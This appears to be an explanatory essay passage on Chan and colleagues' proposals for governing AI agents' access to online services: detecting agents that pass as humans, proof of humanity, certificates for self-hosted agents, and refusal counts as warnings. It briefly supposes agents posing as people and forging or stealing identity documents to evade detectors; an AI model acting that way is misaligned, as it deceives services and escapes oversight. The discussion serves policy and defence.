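Agents that pass as people are the hardest to refuse. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that agents could avoid the official channels and use a website the way a human would. Suppose a shopping site has a million visits a day, of which 950,000 come from people and 10,000 from agents posing as people. The site's detector recognises 90% of these agents and wrongly stops 1% of the people. Each day it will turn away 9,000 agents and 9,500 people. The site can let the people back in if they prove who they are, but then customers have to pass an identity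 check because of a rule about agents.

Detectors may also become less accurate as agents improve. The alternative is to require everyone to prove they are human, at least for risky actions. Chan and colleagues note that agents might forge identity documents or steal real ones, and raise the possibility of letting people prove they are human without revealing who they are. However, a person could still give such a proof to an agent.

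Services could instead accept certificates for self-hosted agents. Chan and colleagues take inspiration from Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that gives websites free security certificates automatically. If certificates are this easy to get, both attackers and honest people who run their own models will keep access. Let's Encrypt checks that an applicant controls a website but doesn't check whether the applicant is honest. A stricter certificate would stop more attackers but would also exclude more hobbyists, small firms and people who run a model at home because they don't want a company to read their questions. Chan and colleagues worry that such users would come under pressure to switch to certified providers, whose own monitoring might be very invasive.

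The case for refusing unidentified agents is therefore strongest in a few places where the danger is high and customers already identify themselves. Chan and colleagues give the example of scientific platforms that handle pathogens or dangerous chemicals. For other services, they suggest that the law could consider an operator's compliance when assigning liability, instead of requiring services to turn unidentified agents away.

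Refusals are easy to count. If laboratories that sell dangerous materials normally turn away five unidentified agents a week and suddenly turn away 50, they have a warning about agents that no provider reports on, without knowing who sent any of them.
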